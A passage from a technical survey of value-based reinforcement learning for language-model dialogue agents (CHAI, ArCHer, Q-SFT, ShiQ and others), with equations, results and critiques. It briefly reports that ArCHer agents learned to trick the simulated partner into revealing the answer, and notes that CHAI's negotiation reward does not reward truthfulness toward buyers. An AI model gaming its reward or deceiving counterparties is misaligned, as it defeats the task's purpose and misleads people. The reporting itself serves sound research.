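### CHAI: a language model proposes and a critic ranks

CHAI, the method of Verma and colleagues, generates utterances with a fine-tuned GPT-2. They tested it on CraigslistBargain, a collection of 6,682 advertisements with conversations in which paid participants played buyer and seller. The model plays the seller. A sale earns 10 times the ratio of the sale price to the list price, and a rejected offer loses 20 points.

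CHAI handles prices separately from words. GPT-2 learns from text with a placeholder for each price. At every turn, GPT-2 writes five replies, CHAI draws five prices, and the critic scores all 25 combinations. CHAI then samples one with probability proportional to exp(Q), because always taking the highest-scoring one made the replies too uniform.

Training uses similar proposals. In the basic variant, proposal sampling, the Bellman target is

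r + γ max Q̄(s′, aᵢ), over candidates a₁, …, a_N from the language model

To save time, Verma and colleagues generated five replies for each logged turn in advance. They drew prices uniformly from 70 to 100 percent of the previous offer, which roughly matches what human sellers did.

A small set of candidates limits overestimation. If five candidates are equally good and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by about 1.2 on average, compared with 4.2 when choosing among 50,000 tokens. But a small set also limits improvement. A reply with probability p under the language model appears among five samples with probability at most 5p, so ranking can make it at most five times as likely. If only one reply in a hundred would save a deal, the five candidates will include such a reply only about 5 percent of the time.

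Two other variants add further protection. The conservative variant adds the conservative Q-learning penalty to the critic's loss. The behavior-regularized variant learns which prices to propose, with a KL penalty for departing from the distribution of logged prices. It computes its targets by averaging over proposals instead of taking the maximum.

Verma and colleagues ran each seller against five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations per buyer. Revenue is the sale price as a fraction of the list price, and a failed negotiation counts as zero.

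| Seller | Negotiations ending in a sale | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, conservative | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| CHAI, proposal sampling | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI, behavior-regularized | 79.8% | 0.65 |
| Best retrieval-based seller | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Earlier text-generating agent trained by reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 0.28 |
| Fine-tuned language model alone | 32.9% | 0.21 |

The retrieval-based seller chooses among hand-designed moves, such as a greeting or a counteroffer, and looks up a sentence to express each one. Conservative CHAI closed significantly more sales than this seller, but the difference in revenue was not significant. CHAI's main advantage over this baseline is that it needs less hand-engineering.

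Most of CHAI's gain over the plain language model came from closing more sales. Dividing revenue by the share of sales gives an average price of 0.76 for conservative CHAI and 0.64 for the language model. The reward favors a safe sale over holding out for a higher price. Suppose the seller can either take a certain sale at 80 percent of the list price, worth 8 points, or hold out for the full price, which the buyer accepts with probability p. Holding out is worth 10p − 20(1 − p) on average, so it is the better choice only if p exceeds 93 percent. For a seller who cared only about revenue, the threshold would be 80 percent.

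The comparison with the language model probably overstates the critic's contribution, because CHAI also draws its prices from a sensible range that its designers chose. In one conversation with a person, the plain language model offered $2,200 to a buyer who had just proposed $3,000. A seller that picked at random from CHAI's own proposals would be a better baseline. The three CHAI variants scored about the same, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of regularizer matters much less than combining a language model with a critic.

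Verma and colleagues also asked 16 people to negotiate twice with each of three sellers and rate them on fluency, coherence, relevance and human-likeness. CHAI with proposal sampling scored 15.84 out of 20, the language model 12.84 and a retrieval-based seller 11.25. These ratings measure the quality of the conversation, not whether CHAI gets better prices from people. The retrieval-based seller was also weak, having closed only 42 percent of sales in simulation. They acknowledge that CHAI's reward doesn't encourage it to be truthful, which is a serious gap in a system that describes used goods to buyers.

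### Token and utterance critics on the same task

Snell and colleagues compared the two kinds of critic on their image dialogues with the yes-or-no penalty. The utterance-level methods sampled 4, 8 or 16 complete questions and asked the one with the highest Q-value. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings | Seconds per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
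| Token-level ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 | 5.1 |
| CHAI | −5.57 | 1.11 | 12.1 |
| Utterance-level ILQL | −5.89 | 0.51 | 22.1 |
| Utterance-level one-step method | −7.35 | 0.21 | 20.4 |

With good settings, CHAI matched token-level ILQL. The gap between the two versions of ILQL is only about 1.7 times its standard error, if the published margins are standard errors. So on this task, speed and easier tuning are stronger reasons to work at the token level than the best achievable score. The speed difference also depends partly on the code, since each implementation had its own optimizations.

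Snell and colleagues argue that token-level values make the search over utterances more efficient because they guide the text as the model writes it. Making each token in a ten-token utterance 1.5 times as likely makes the whole utterance about 58 times as likely, whereas ranking 16 samples can raise its probability at most 16-fold. However, a token-level critic has to judge unfinished sentences, while an utterance-level critic sees the complete text.

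Repeated backups improved the score over the one-step method by 1.46 points at the utterance level, but only 0.34 points at the token level. The utterance-level one-step method barely beat filtered behavior cloning, which scored −7.48.

### ArCHer: training the writer against the utterance critic

CHAI leaves its language model unchanged, so the critic can never get a reply that the model would not propose. In ArCHer, Zhou and colleagues use an utterance-level critic to train the model that writes the replies, which they call the actor. The critic has two losses:

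loss for Q: (r + γV̄(s′) − Q(s, a))²

loss for V: (Q̄(s, a′) − V(s))²

Here a is a complete utterance from stored experience, and s′ is the context after the other party has answered. The current actor writes a new utterance, a′, in the stored context s. V therefore learns the average value of what the actor would say now, and neither loss requires a maximum over utterances. As in ILQL, V̄ and Q̄ are slowly updated target copies. Two pairs of heads on a shared RoBERTa transformer output the values, and training uses the lower estimates.

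The actor still generates one token at a time. Its training maximizes

A(s, a) Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

averaged over utterances that the actor itself writes, where A = Q − V. This is a policy gradient, an update that makes sampled actions more or less likely according to their reward. Here the reward is the utterance's advantage, which arrives at the end-of-utterance token. The procedure is the same as in standard reinforcement learning for single replies, except that the advantage replaces a reward model's score. No partner has to answer these practice replies, so the actor can write many of them for each stored context.

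The guessing game shows how the values and the actor improve together. Suppose that at the midpoint the actor asks about water 10 percent of the time and wastes its question otherwise. V at the midpoint is then 0.1, so the water question has an advantage of 0.9 and a wasted question has an advantage of −0.1. The policy gradient makes the actor ask about water more often. Once it does so 90 percent of the time, V at the midpoint rises to 0.9, and the next backup raises the value of the free opening question. Repeated updates can make a rare utterance dominant, which ranking a few samples cannot do.

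One weakness is that every token in an utterance receives the same advantage, even if only one word mattered, which makes the updates noisy for long utterances. Zhou and colleagues tried adding a network that predicts the advantage from the words so far, and subtracted its prediction from the reward at each token. This change helped considerably in Guess My City, a game in which the agent asks open questions to identify a city.

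### How much error the shorter horizon removes

Zhou and colleagues support the utterance-level critic with a theorem about evaluating a fixed policy. If each utterance has up to L tokens and the discount is γ per utterance, the worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantages is γ√L times as large for a token-level critic as for an utterance-level one. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6.

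The ratio of 7.6 comes from two opposing effects. With γ = 0.95, errors can accumulate over an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ), or 20 utterances. For utterances of L = 64 tokens, the equivalent discount per token is γ^(1/L), which gives a horizon of about 1,250 tokens. According to the proof, the horizon grows by a factor of at least γL, or 61. But each logged utterance also supplies 64 token transitions, and the extra data reduces the bound by a factor of √L, or 8, which leaves 61/8, or 7.6. In the detailed version of the theorem, the ratio can reach γL^(3/4), or about 21, when statistical error is small.

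These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that a token-level critic will be less accurate. They also describe different quantities, the advantage of a whole utterance in one case and of a single token in the other. The proof assumes that token-level critics have L times as much data, which favors them because all the tokens in an utterance share the same outcome. The theorem also assumes equally good coverage of the policy's choices at both levels, and Zhou and colleagues show that splitting utterances into tokens does not change their measure of coverage.

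### Online results

ArCHer's best-known result comes from online training, where the agent keeps playing games and adding them to its data. Zhou and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 actors on a detective story, two versions of Twenty Questions, Guess My City, and WebShop, a simulated online store. ArCHer outperformed the other training methods on every task except the detective story, where it matched the best of them.

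In Twenty Questions, the agent loses 1 point for every question until it names the object, so a lost game scores −20. PPO, the standard online method, needed more than 100,000 samples to score just above −17. ArCHer reached that score with fewer than 1,000, hence the claim that it is about 100 times as sample-efficient. That threshold is low, since behavior cloning scored −16.8 on the same game in the offline experiments. The comparison also measures interactions with the environment, not computation, and ArCHer uses additional computation for practice replies and critic updates.

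ArCHer keeps learning from old games, which PPO discards after each update. TD learning makes this reuse possible because a Bellman target uses the current estimate of what follows, whereas a Monte Carlo return from an old game reflects how an earlier actor finished it. When Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on Monte Carlo returns instead, it learned faster at first but did not improve reliably.

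The ArCHer paper also adapts CHAI to online learning by removing its conservatism penalty. This version improved faster than ArCHer at first but often settled at a lower level, which the paper attributes to CHAI's frozen language model. The paper gives no scores for token-level DQN, which applies Q-learning directly to tokens, or for ILQL. Token-level DQN never succeeded on the tasks, and ILQL took more than ten days to train on one of them. These reports suggest that token-level Q-learning is hard to run, but they don't measure ArCHer against a well-tuned token-level method.

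Some of the learned behavior exploited the simulator. In Guess My City, agents learned to trick the language model playing the other party into revealing the city's name. Zhou and colleagues blocked this by replacing any answer that contained the name. Even so, some trained agents ended up repeating fragments such as "Is the city you are from London", which the simulated speaker still answered.

### The same actor without new games

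ArCHer needs different losses for offline learning. It trains V with expectile regression and the actor with advantage-weighted regression on whole logged utterances. Zhou and colleagues tested several combinations of losses on the 100,000 recorded games of Twenty Questions.

| Critic | Actor | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Expectile | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.1 |
| SARSA | Advantage-weighted regression | −14.5 |
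| Expectile | Policy gradient with a cloning loss | −15.3 |
| None | Filtered behavior cloning | −15.4 |
| None | Behavior cloning | −16.8 |
| Expectile | Policy gradient alone | −20 |

The unconstrained policy gradient produced the lowest possible score. It samples new questions, uses the critic to estimate their advantages, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The critic can overrate questions that aren't in the log, like the word "Seven" in the guessing game, and offline training has no new games to correct it. Zhou and colleagues attribute the collapse to having no constraint against out-of-distribution actions. A similar policy gradient worked in their online experiments because the agent asked the questions it had learned to prefer, so the critic could correct its mistakes.

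Adding a cloning loss prevented the collapse, and advantage-weighted regression, which trains the actor only on logged questions, did better still.

Repeated policy improvement adds less than the first step. SARSA uses the next logged utterance in each target, so it estimates the behavior policy's own values, and combining it with the weighted actor gives a one-step method. That method scores 2.3 points above behavior cloning, and the best version, which uses an expectile critic instead, gains another 0.4. Zhou and colleagues take the 0.4-point difference as evidence for maximizing over actions in the targets, but the table gives no spread across training runs. They call the offline study preliminary, and it includes neither ILQL nor CHAI. The study therefore supports the utterance-level method over behavior cloning, but it doesn't show that scoring whole utterances works better offline than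 scoring tokens.

The description of the offline critic is also inconsistent. The formula for V uses utterances sampled from the actor, but an appendix describes the critic update as independent of the actor's current policy. Implicit Q-learning protects against errors on unseen actions by evaluating Q only on logged ones. If V instead learns from the actor's utterances, Q's errors on unseen text can enter the Bellman targets. Advantage-weighted regression would limit this effect by keeping the actor close to the logged utterances.

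### Adding a planner above the utterances

Even with whole utterances as actions, a long task can require dozens of decisions before the reward arrives. *Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds another level to the hierarchy with GLIDER, in which a planner writes a subtask and a controller carries it out through a series of text commands. In one recorded task from ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, the agent has to find an animal and put it in a red box. The eight commands form three subtasks: find the animal, take it to the kitchen and place it in the box. The planner's critic therefore covers three steps instead of eight.

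The planner receives the total environment reward earned during a subtask as a single reward. The controller receives 1 if the subtask succeeds and 0 otherwise. One language model serves as both planner and controller, with a prompt indicating the current level. For each level, a critic scores whole subtasks or commands, and the actor learns through advantage-weighted regression.

Hu and colleagues first train the agent by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, which GPT-4 divided into subtasks. They then apply offline reinforcement learning to a mix of demonstrations and weaker attempts. The weaker attempts came from running partly trained models on the tasks, so collecting the data required a simulator, although the data stays fixed during training.

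On unseen variants of the ScienceWorld tasks, their ablations with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 gave these scores out of 100:

| Agent | Supervised only | Offline reinforcement learning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without planner | 41.9 | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| With planner | 50.2 | 57.1 | 68.3 |

The planner and offline learning each add more when used together. After supervised fine-tuning, offline learning adds 12 points without the planner and 18 with it. The strongest competing method, which explores the environment and learns from pairs of better and worse attempts, scored 52.3. Without the planner, the offline agent would have beaten it by less than two points.

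These results do not isolate the effect of Q-learning, because the offline stage also adds the weaker attempts to the training data. The ablations do not include filtered cloning on the same mixture or a one-step critic. Hu and colleagues say the expectile loss guards against overly optimistic values, but setting τ above 0.5 raises V. As in ArCHer, the protection would come from using only logged actions, but their formula for V also samples from the actor.

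The composition of the log had an even larger effect. The score of 68.3 came from a log with one demonstration for every two weaker attempts. Demonstrations alone gave 29.7 and weaker attempts alone 36.0. Both scores are far below the 50.2 that the agent with a planner reached through supervised fine-tuning, so the offline stage appears to have made the agent worse when the mixture was poor. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations are too similar to cover enough situations. Demonstrations also give a critic few examples of what happens after a bad choice.

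### A multi-turn value as a single-turn reward

Companies that run chatbots can usually collect new conversations between training rounds, even if they cannot train on live users. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2026) design a method for this setting in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. In each round, they deploy the current policy π, record complete conversations and train a critic to predict the Monte Carlo return from each context and reply. This critic approximates Q^π, the expected return if the agent gives a particular reply and then continues to follow π.

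They then use the critic as the reward model in GRPO, a standard method for training models on single replies. GRPO samples several replies to the same context and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The critic's score includes the expected effect of a reply on the rest of the conversation, so training doesn't need a simulator to play out the remaining turns.

A reward for single replies can improve the whole conversation because of a standard result about policies. Suppose the new policy π′ writes only the first reply and the old policy π takes over afterwards. Q^π is the expected outcome of this arrangement, so a better score means a better outcome. Now let π′ write the second reply as well. The same argument applies to the context it finds there, and so on through the conversation. Adding up the gains gives

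V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[Σ γᵗ (average Q^π(sₜ, a) under π′ − average Q^π(sₜ, a) under π)]

where the contexts sₜ come from conversations with π′. If π′ scores at least as well as π in every context, every term is nonnegative and the new policy can't be worse overall.

With a learned critic, the guarantee weakens. If the critic's error is at most ε for every possible reply and GRPO finds the best policy for its scores, the new policy could still be worse than the old one by up to 2ε/(1 − γ). Jiang and colleagues use a discount of 0.9 per turn, so an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 0.2. A penalty for departing from the old policy would improve the bound, but their experiments do not use one. Keeping the error small on every reply is also the hardest requirement to meet with text, as ArCHer's score of −20 illustrates. In Jiang and colleagues' method, however, each round starts with the policy that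 produced its log, and the next deployment can expose the critic's mistakes.

New deployments do not solve every coverage problem. In the guessing game with a consolation prize of 0.6, the free opening question is worth only 0.5 under π. A first round of training would therefore teach the agent to take the prize, and to ask about water if it reached the midpoint. The free question is worth 1 under this improved policy, but if the agent now always takes the prize, the next log will contain no games that open with that question. Repeated backups on the original log could find the better opening.

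Because a nearly deterministic policy produces too narrow a log, Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the agent's tone, reply length and other traits during data collection. But the returns would then come from a different policy, so the critic would need TD learning or another correction. They avoid estimating the optimal policy's values directly, because that requires maximizing over replies and repeated improvement can quickly move beyond the data.

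They tested the method on six negotiation tasks, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on both sides. Each of the four rounds produced 400 conversations. The scores below are average discounted returns on new scenarios, and each task has its own scale.

| Task | Initial model | ArCHer, offline variant | Single-turn GRPO | Iterative Policy Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist bargaining | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
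| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

Single-turn GRPO ignores later turns, so comparing with its column shows how much the multi-turn value contributes. The difference is negligible on Craigslist bargaining but larger for dividing household items, the job offer and the project alliance, where an agent can trade something it values less for something it values more. Camping supplies are the exception. The best score there, 0.54, came from a method that learns from whether each conversation ended in agreement.

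Part of the improvement comes from the trained agents' shorter conversations. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the same deal two turns earlier raises the return by 23 percent. The deals themselves also improved in all six tasks.

Iterative Policy Optimization beat ArCHer's offline variant on five tasks when both went through the same rounds of deployment and retraining. The critic's architecture does not explain the lead. When Jiang and colleagues gave ArCHer the architecture of their own critic, small value heads on a frozen copy of the language model (a design related to that of Digi-Q, a method for agents that operate phones), it scored lower than the original ArCHer on every task. The experiment does not separate the effects of two other differences: ArCHer learns its values through expectile backups instead of Monte Carlo returns, and its actor can only reweight logged replies,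 while GRPO samples new ones.

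## Storing Q-values in the model's own token probabilities and logits

Most of the critics described so far add new value heads to a transformer. The transformer may be pre-trained, but the heads start from random weights. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) suspect that this is one reason Q-learning on language models often does no better than supervised fine-tuning. Pretraining teaches a model which tokens are plausible, and its logits, the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, encode that knowledge. A new head can use the model's internal features, but it has to learn a value for each of some 50,000 tokens from scratch.

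They also blame the regression loss, citing earlier work that attributes poor scaling to regression on moving targets. They propose dropping the value heads and storing Q-values in the token probabilities. Training can then start from the pre-trained probabilities and use a loss close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

The complaint about discarded logits applies only partly to ILQL, whose generation rule still uses the base model's log-probabilities.

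### A fine-tuning loss weighted by value

Q-SFT first fine-tunes a base model on the log in the usual way to estimate the behavior policy π_β(a|h). It then trains a second copy of the pre-trained model, whose probabilities p(a|h) are meant to represent values. This requires returns between 0 and 1, so rewards need rescaling in tasks where some are negative.

For a logged token a after history h, with reward r and next history h′, the target is

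y = r + γ max p̄(b|h′) / π_β(b|h′)

where the maximum runs over every token b in the vocabulary and p̄ is a slowly updated target copy. With N tokens in the vocabulary, the loss is

−y log p(a|h) − Σ [(1 − y)/(N − 1)] log p(b|h)

and the sum runs over all tokens except a. If the target is 1, this is the ordinary fine-tuning loss. If the target is 0.3, the loss asks for a probability of 0.3 on the logged token and spreads the other 0.7 evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

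Dividing by π_β corrects for token frequency. Common tokens contribute to the loss more often than rare ones, so a token's learned probability approaches its value multiplied by its frequency in the logged data. Dividing by that frequency should recover the value.

Q-SFT replaces the squared-error loss used to fit the targets, but the targets still depend on a model that changes during training.

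For tokens with a true value of at least 1/(N − 1), a theorem by Hong and colleagues gives two bounds on the learned probability:

Q\*(h, a) ≥ p(a|h) ≥ π_β(a|h) Q\*(h, a)

If both bounds hold, the learned probability is a conservative estimate that never exceeds the optimal value Q\*.

### How rare tokens inflate the targets

The lowest point of the loss shows where the even spreading causes trouble. Averaged over everything that logged speakers did after history h, the total weight on log p(a|h) is

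w(a) = π_β(a) y(a) + Σ π_β(b) (1 − y(b)) / (N − 1)

where the sum again leaves out a. These weights add up to 1 over the vocabulary. As long as none is negative, the loss is lowest when p(a|h) = w(a). Dividing by π_β(a) gives the ratio that the backup uses:

p(a|h) / π_β(a|h) = y(a) + [1/π_β(a)] Σ π_β(b) (1 − y(b)) / (N − 1)

The ratio equals the target plus an extra term, which is negligible for common tokens but grows without limit as π_β(a) approaches zero.

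In the larger log of the guessing game, one player in ten at the midpoint starts with "Does" and wins, and nine in ten start with "Is" and score nothing. With 50,000 other tokens to share the leftover weight, the loss leads to these values:

| Token | Base model's probability | True value | Learned probability | Ratio used in the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| "Is" | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
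| "Seven" | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000018 | 18 |

The backup takes the largest ratio, so the target for the free opening question is 18 instead of 1. If the base probability of "Seven" were one in ten million, the target would be 180.

The error can also make the backup rank contexts in the wrong order. If nine in ten players at the midpoint had asked the winning question, the leftover weight would be 0.1 instead of 0.9, and the ratio for "Seven" would be 2. The backup would then value the midpoint at 2, which is lower than the 18 it assigns when most players waste their turn.

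A neural network may not reach these exact probabilities, but the leftover is large enough to affect training substantially. In the first example, it makes up 90 percent of the loss's total weight. It also pulls the model toward a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, far from the pre-trained probabilities that the method was supposed to preserve.

### What the proof leaves open

Even without very rare tokens, the largest ratio is always at least 1. Both p and π_β sum to 1 over the vocabulary, so p can't be lower than π_β for every token. Since the highest possible return is also 1, the backup gives every context a value at least as high as that of certain success.

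This contradicts the upper bound in the theorem. Suppose all tokens are equally common at the last step of an episode and each earns 0.2. The loss then makes each token's learned probability equal to its base probability, so every ratio is 1. Without discounting, the target for the preceding token is 1, although that token's true value is 0.2. If nine in ten logged speakers chose that token, its learned probability is at least 0.9, far above 0.2.

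The last step of the proof has a gap. Hong and colleagues show that the learned probability is at most the backup's target, then conclude that it is at most Q\*. That conclusion requires the largest ratio in the next context to be at most that context's true value. But they prove only that each ratio is at least the token's true value, and their argument gives no upper bound on the ratios.

When a target y exceeds 1, the leftover weight 1 − y is negative, so lowering the probability of unlogged tokens reduces the loss without limit. As those probabilities fall, their ratios fall too, and the largest ratio may settle near 1. With a target near 1, the loss becomes ordinary fine-tuning again, so the model would learn little about reward at earlier tokens.

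The published algorithm and its list of settings include no limit on the targets. Capping the ratio at 1 would not help, since every future value would then be exactly 1. Taking the maximum only over tokens that are reasonably likely under the base model would work better. In the guessing game, this restriction would exclude "Seven" and give the correct value of 1.

Hong and colleagues introduce their idea with a version that offers another remedy, giving all the leftover weight to one dummy token. The learned probability of every other token is then its frequency times its target, so the ratio equals the target exactly. For tokens missing from the log, the ratio would still compare two tiny and unreliable probabilities. Hong and colleagues chose to spread the weight instead because this acts as label smoothing, a common way to keep a model from becoming overconfident.

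### Steering by value times frequency

To generate text, Q-SFT multiplies each base probability by an exponential, as logit perturbation does, but with the learned probability in place of the Q-value:

π(a|h) ∝ π_β(a|h) exp(β p(a|h))

For a typical token, p is close to π_β Q, so Q-SFT's rule raises a rare token's probability only slightly, however valuable the token is. At the midpoint, the learned probabilities are 0.1 for "Does" and 0 for "Is". At β = 4, Q-SFT's rule raises the probability of choosing "Does" from 10 to 14 percent, while ILQL's rule with correct Q-values raises it to 86 percent. Q-SFT would need β = 40 to match that.

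The rule also favors common tokens even when their values are equal. Suppose two tokens both have a value of 1 and base probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Their learned probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.4, and at β = 8 the rule raises the more common token's probability to 88 percent. This resembles generating from the base model at a lower temperature, which can itself improve play if the most common move is usually sensible. The published comparisons do not include a fine-tuned model sampled at several temperatures, which would have been a useful control.

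In return, the rule barely boosts junk tokens. "Seven" has an inflated ratio of 18, but its learned probability is only 0.000018, so the exponential leaves its share almost unchanged.

Hong and colleagues set β to 1 for Twenty Questions, WebShop and the household tasks, 4 for Wordle and 8 for chess. Because p cannot exceed 1, a β of 1 can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most 2.7. These changes can add up over the tokens of a question, but they leave little room to make an unusual question likely.

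### Results from 345 million parameters upward

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) for Twenty Questions and WebShop. For chess and Wordle, they trained the network from random weights because the text of these games is very unlike ordinary language. They also prompted GPT-3.5, a much larger model, to reason step by step before acting. Higher scores are better in every row.

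| Task | Prompted GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning | Earlier value-based method | Q-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions | −13.2 | −17.3 | ILQL: −14.2 | −13.1 |
| Wordle | −4.96 | −3.81 | ILQL: −2.08 | −2.11 |
| Chess | 0 | 0.11 | ILQL: 0.09 | 0.15 |
| WebShop | 0.60 | 0.55 | Offline ArCHer: 0.57 | 0.63 |

Q-SFT clearly beat plain fine-tuning on Twenty Questions and Wordle. Its lead over the earlier value-based methods is less certain, because each score averages only 100 trials and the tables give no measure of spread. Q-SFT tied with ILQL on Wordle and led it by 1.1 points on Twenty Questions. That lead is about 1.6 standard errors if Twenty Questions scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 5.

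The largest differences came from ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks with text and images, where the fine-tuned model was LLaVA-1.6, a vision-language model. Averaged over the six types of task, Q-SFT succeeded 22 percent of the time, plain fine-tuning 14 percent and ILQL under 10 percent. ILQL did worse than plain fine-tuning on four of the six types. Plain fine-tuning never succeeded on tasks that involve cleaning or cooling an object, while Q-SFT succeeded on 19 and 18 percent of them, respectively. But the prompted GPT-3.5 agent that produced the log had completed 34 percent of its tasks. The mix of tasks may differ, but Q-SFT probably did worse than the policy it learned from.

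These results offer limited support for the diagnosis about pretraining. Preserved pretraining cannot explain the lead in chess, since both methods started from random weights. It also cannot explain the results of a test on simulated robot arms, where Q-SFT roughly matched Q-transformer, a value-based method designed for robots. Q-SFT picked up objects in 94 percent of trials, compared with 92 percent for Q-transformer, and placed them correctly in 64 percent, compared with 68 percent.

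A better test used a tenth of the Twenty Questions log and GPT-2 models about two and five times as large. Pretrained knowledge should matter more with so little data, and Q-SFT outscored ILQL by a wide margin at the larger sizes. This fits the diagnosis, but the methods also differ in their loss, backups and generation rule, any of which could explain the gap. Testing an ILQL critic whose Q heads start from the language model's own output layer would isolate the effect of randomly initialized heads.

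The comparisons also leave out filtered behavior cloning and one-step methods. A one-step version of Q-SFT would be especially informative given the problem with the backup, because it would show whether the repeated backups improve its scores.

### Reading logits as values

*ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025) also aims to use the pre-trained logits, but points out that Q-SFT's theory does not guarantee the best policy even under ideal conditions, and that Q-SFT still requires a target copy and has to run two models to generate text. Two other methods also connect values to a model's token scores. *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats the logits as Q-values, as ShiQ does. *Q♯* (pronounced "Q-sharp"; Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the main model unchanged and trains a smaller one to steer it.

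| Method | Training data in the language experiments | Tested over several turns | Models needed for generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-SFT | Fixed log | Yes | Two |
| ShiQ | Fixed log | Yes, on a small set of tool-use tasks | One |
| Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization | New samples at every step | No | One |
| Q-sharp | New samples in each round | No | Two |

So only Q-SFT and ShiQ have evidence from offline training on multi-turn tasks. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a June 2026 survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, describes value-based methods and TD-style bootstrapping as largely unexplored for language models.

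All three newer methods start from the KL-control objective, which subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence from a reference model π_ref. The optimal policy has the same form as ILQL's generation rule, with π_ref as the base model, β = 1/λ, and a Q that already subtracts the penalties for later tokens. Its log-probabilities are log π_ref + Q/λ, up to a constant in each context. If a model's logits equal this sum, their softmax is the optimal policy, so the model can generate text without a separate critic or reference model. Ψ-learning, which Snell and colleagues found unstable on GPT-2, also stores its values this way.

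ShiQ addresses a problem with starting from pre-trained logits. Adding the same number to every logit in a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, so pretraining does not determine the logits' overall level. In the Bellman equation, however, that level represents the value of the context. Even if every reward were zero, training would start by correcting the levels, which could damage the generated text.

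Clavier and colleagues therefore measure every value as a change from the reference model. With logits ℓ, the value of a context is

V(h) = λ [log Σ exp ℓ(h, b) − log Σ exp ℓ_ref(h, b)]

which starts at zero everywhere. Without discounting, the best logits satisfy the following equation from any point t in a response to its end:

V(h_t) = Σ [r_k − λ log(π(a_k|h_k) / π_ref(a_k|h_k))]

The sum covers token t and every token after it. Suppose λ is 0.1, the remaining reward is 1, and the trained model makes the rest of the response 20 times as likely as the reference model does. The penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, so V(h_t) should be about 0.7. ShiQ's loss is the squared difference between the two sides, summed over all tokens. A reward at the end affects the first token in a single update, without a target copy or repeated backups.

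The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. In single-turn tests with rewards for helpful and harmless replies, ShiQ did about as well as a method that compares two replies to each prompt, although ShiQ uses only one. A version with one-step backups failed to carry the reward back from the end of the reply, and a version without the shift also did worse. These comparisons support both changes, at least for single replies.

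The multi-turn test used BFCL-V3, in which a model must call software functions in the right order during a dialogue. ShiQ outscored two methods that use only the total reward of each conversation. The result is suggestive at best, because there were only 160 training examples and 40 test examples. A simpler version of ShiQ, which applies the equation only to whole trajectories, did equally well on this test. Clavier and colleagues did not compare ShiQ with ILQL or Q-SFT.

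Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization takes a similar shortcut by summing the Bellman errors of all the tokens in a response and squaring the total, so it needs only one reward for the whole response. Yuan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the method comes close to the best policy even though errors of opposite sign can cancel in the sum and lower the loss. The data may come from any policy that covers the relevant contexts and tokens, so the theory allows offline training.

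The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on single-turn mathematics problems, sampling new responses from the current model at every step. With four responses per problem, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4 percent over six benchmarks, compared with 44.1 percent when trained with GRPO. With one response per problem, it averaged 42.9 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for PPO, and the method used a third less memory than PPO because it has no critic. These results are good evidence that logits can serve as values in a practical training run, but they do not show whether the method can learn from previously collected responses.

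Both methods also have a problem with conversations, because the equation above holds for every trajectory only if the model's choices determine everything that happens. Suppose a seller makes the same offer in two logged conversations, and only one buyer happens to accept. The left-hand side is the same in both, but the rewards on the right are 1 and 0. The loss can reduce the mismatch by making whatever the seller wrote after the lucky reply more likely, and whatever came after the unlucky one less likely. Clavier and colleagues say that their results generally extend to random transitions, but in that case the equation holds only on average, so the squared error of a single trajectory includes differences due to chance.

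### Predicting the distribution of returns

Q-sharp also relies on the model controlling what happens next. When it does, the best value under the KL penalty depends only on how the reference model's own attempts turn out:

Q(h, a) = λ log E[exp(R/λ)]

Here R is the total reward when the reference model completes the text after token a, and E is the average over its possible completions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues can therefore train on observed outcomes, without backups or moving targets. For a mathematics problem with a right-or-wrong reward, the guide model only has to predict the probability that the reference model answers correctly.

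An example from the paper shows why the method needs the whole distribution of rewards. One branch always earns 0.1. On the other, the reference model earns 1 in 5 percent of its attempts and 0 in the rest. The averages are 0.1 and 0.05, so a guide that uses averages ranks the first branch higher, as a one-step method would. With λ = 0.1, the formula values the second branch at about 0.70, because the guide will steer the model to the continuation that earns 1 instead of letting it repeat the reference model's poor choices.

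To produce training data, the steered model writes a solution up to a random point, the frozen reference model finishes it, and the result provides the label. This trains the guide on the kind of text it will be used on. The guide doesn't depend on the steering strength λ, so users can change λ without retraining.

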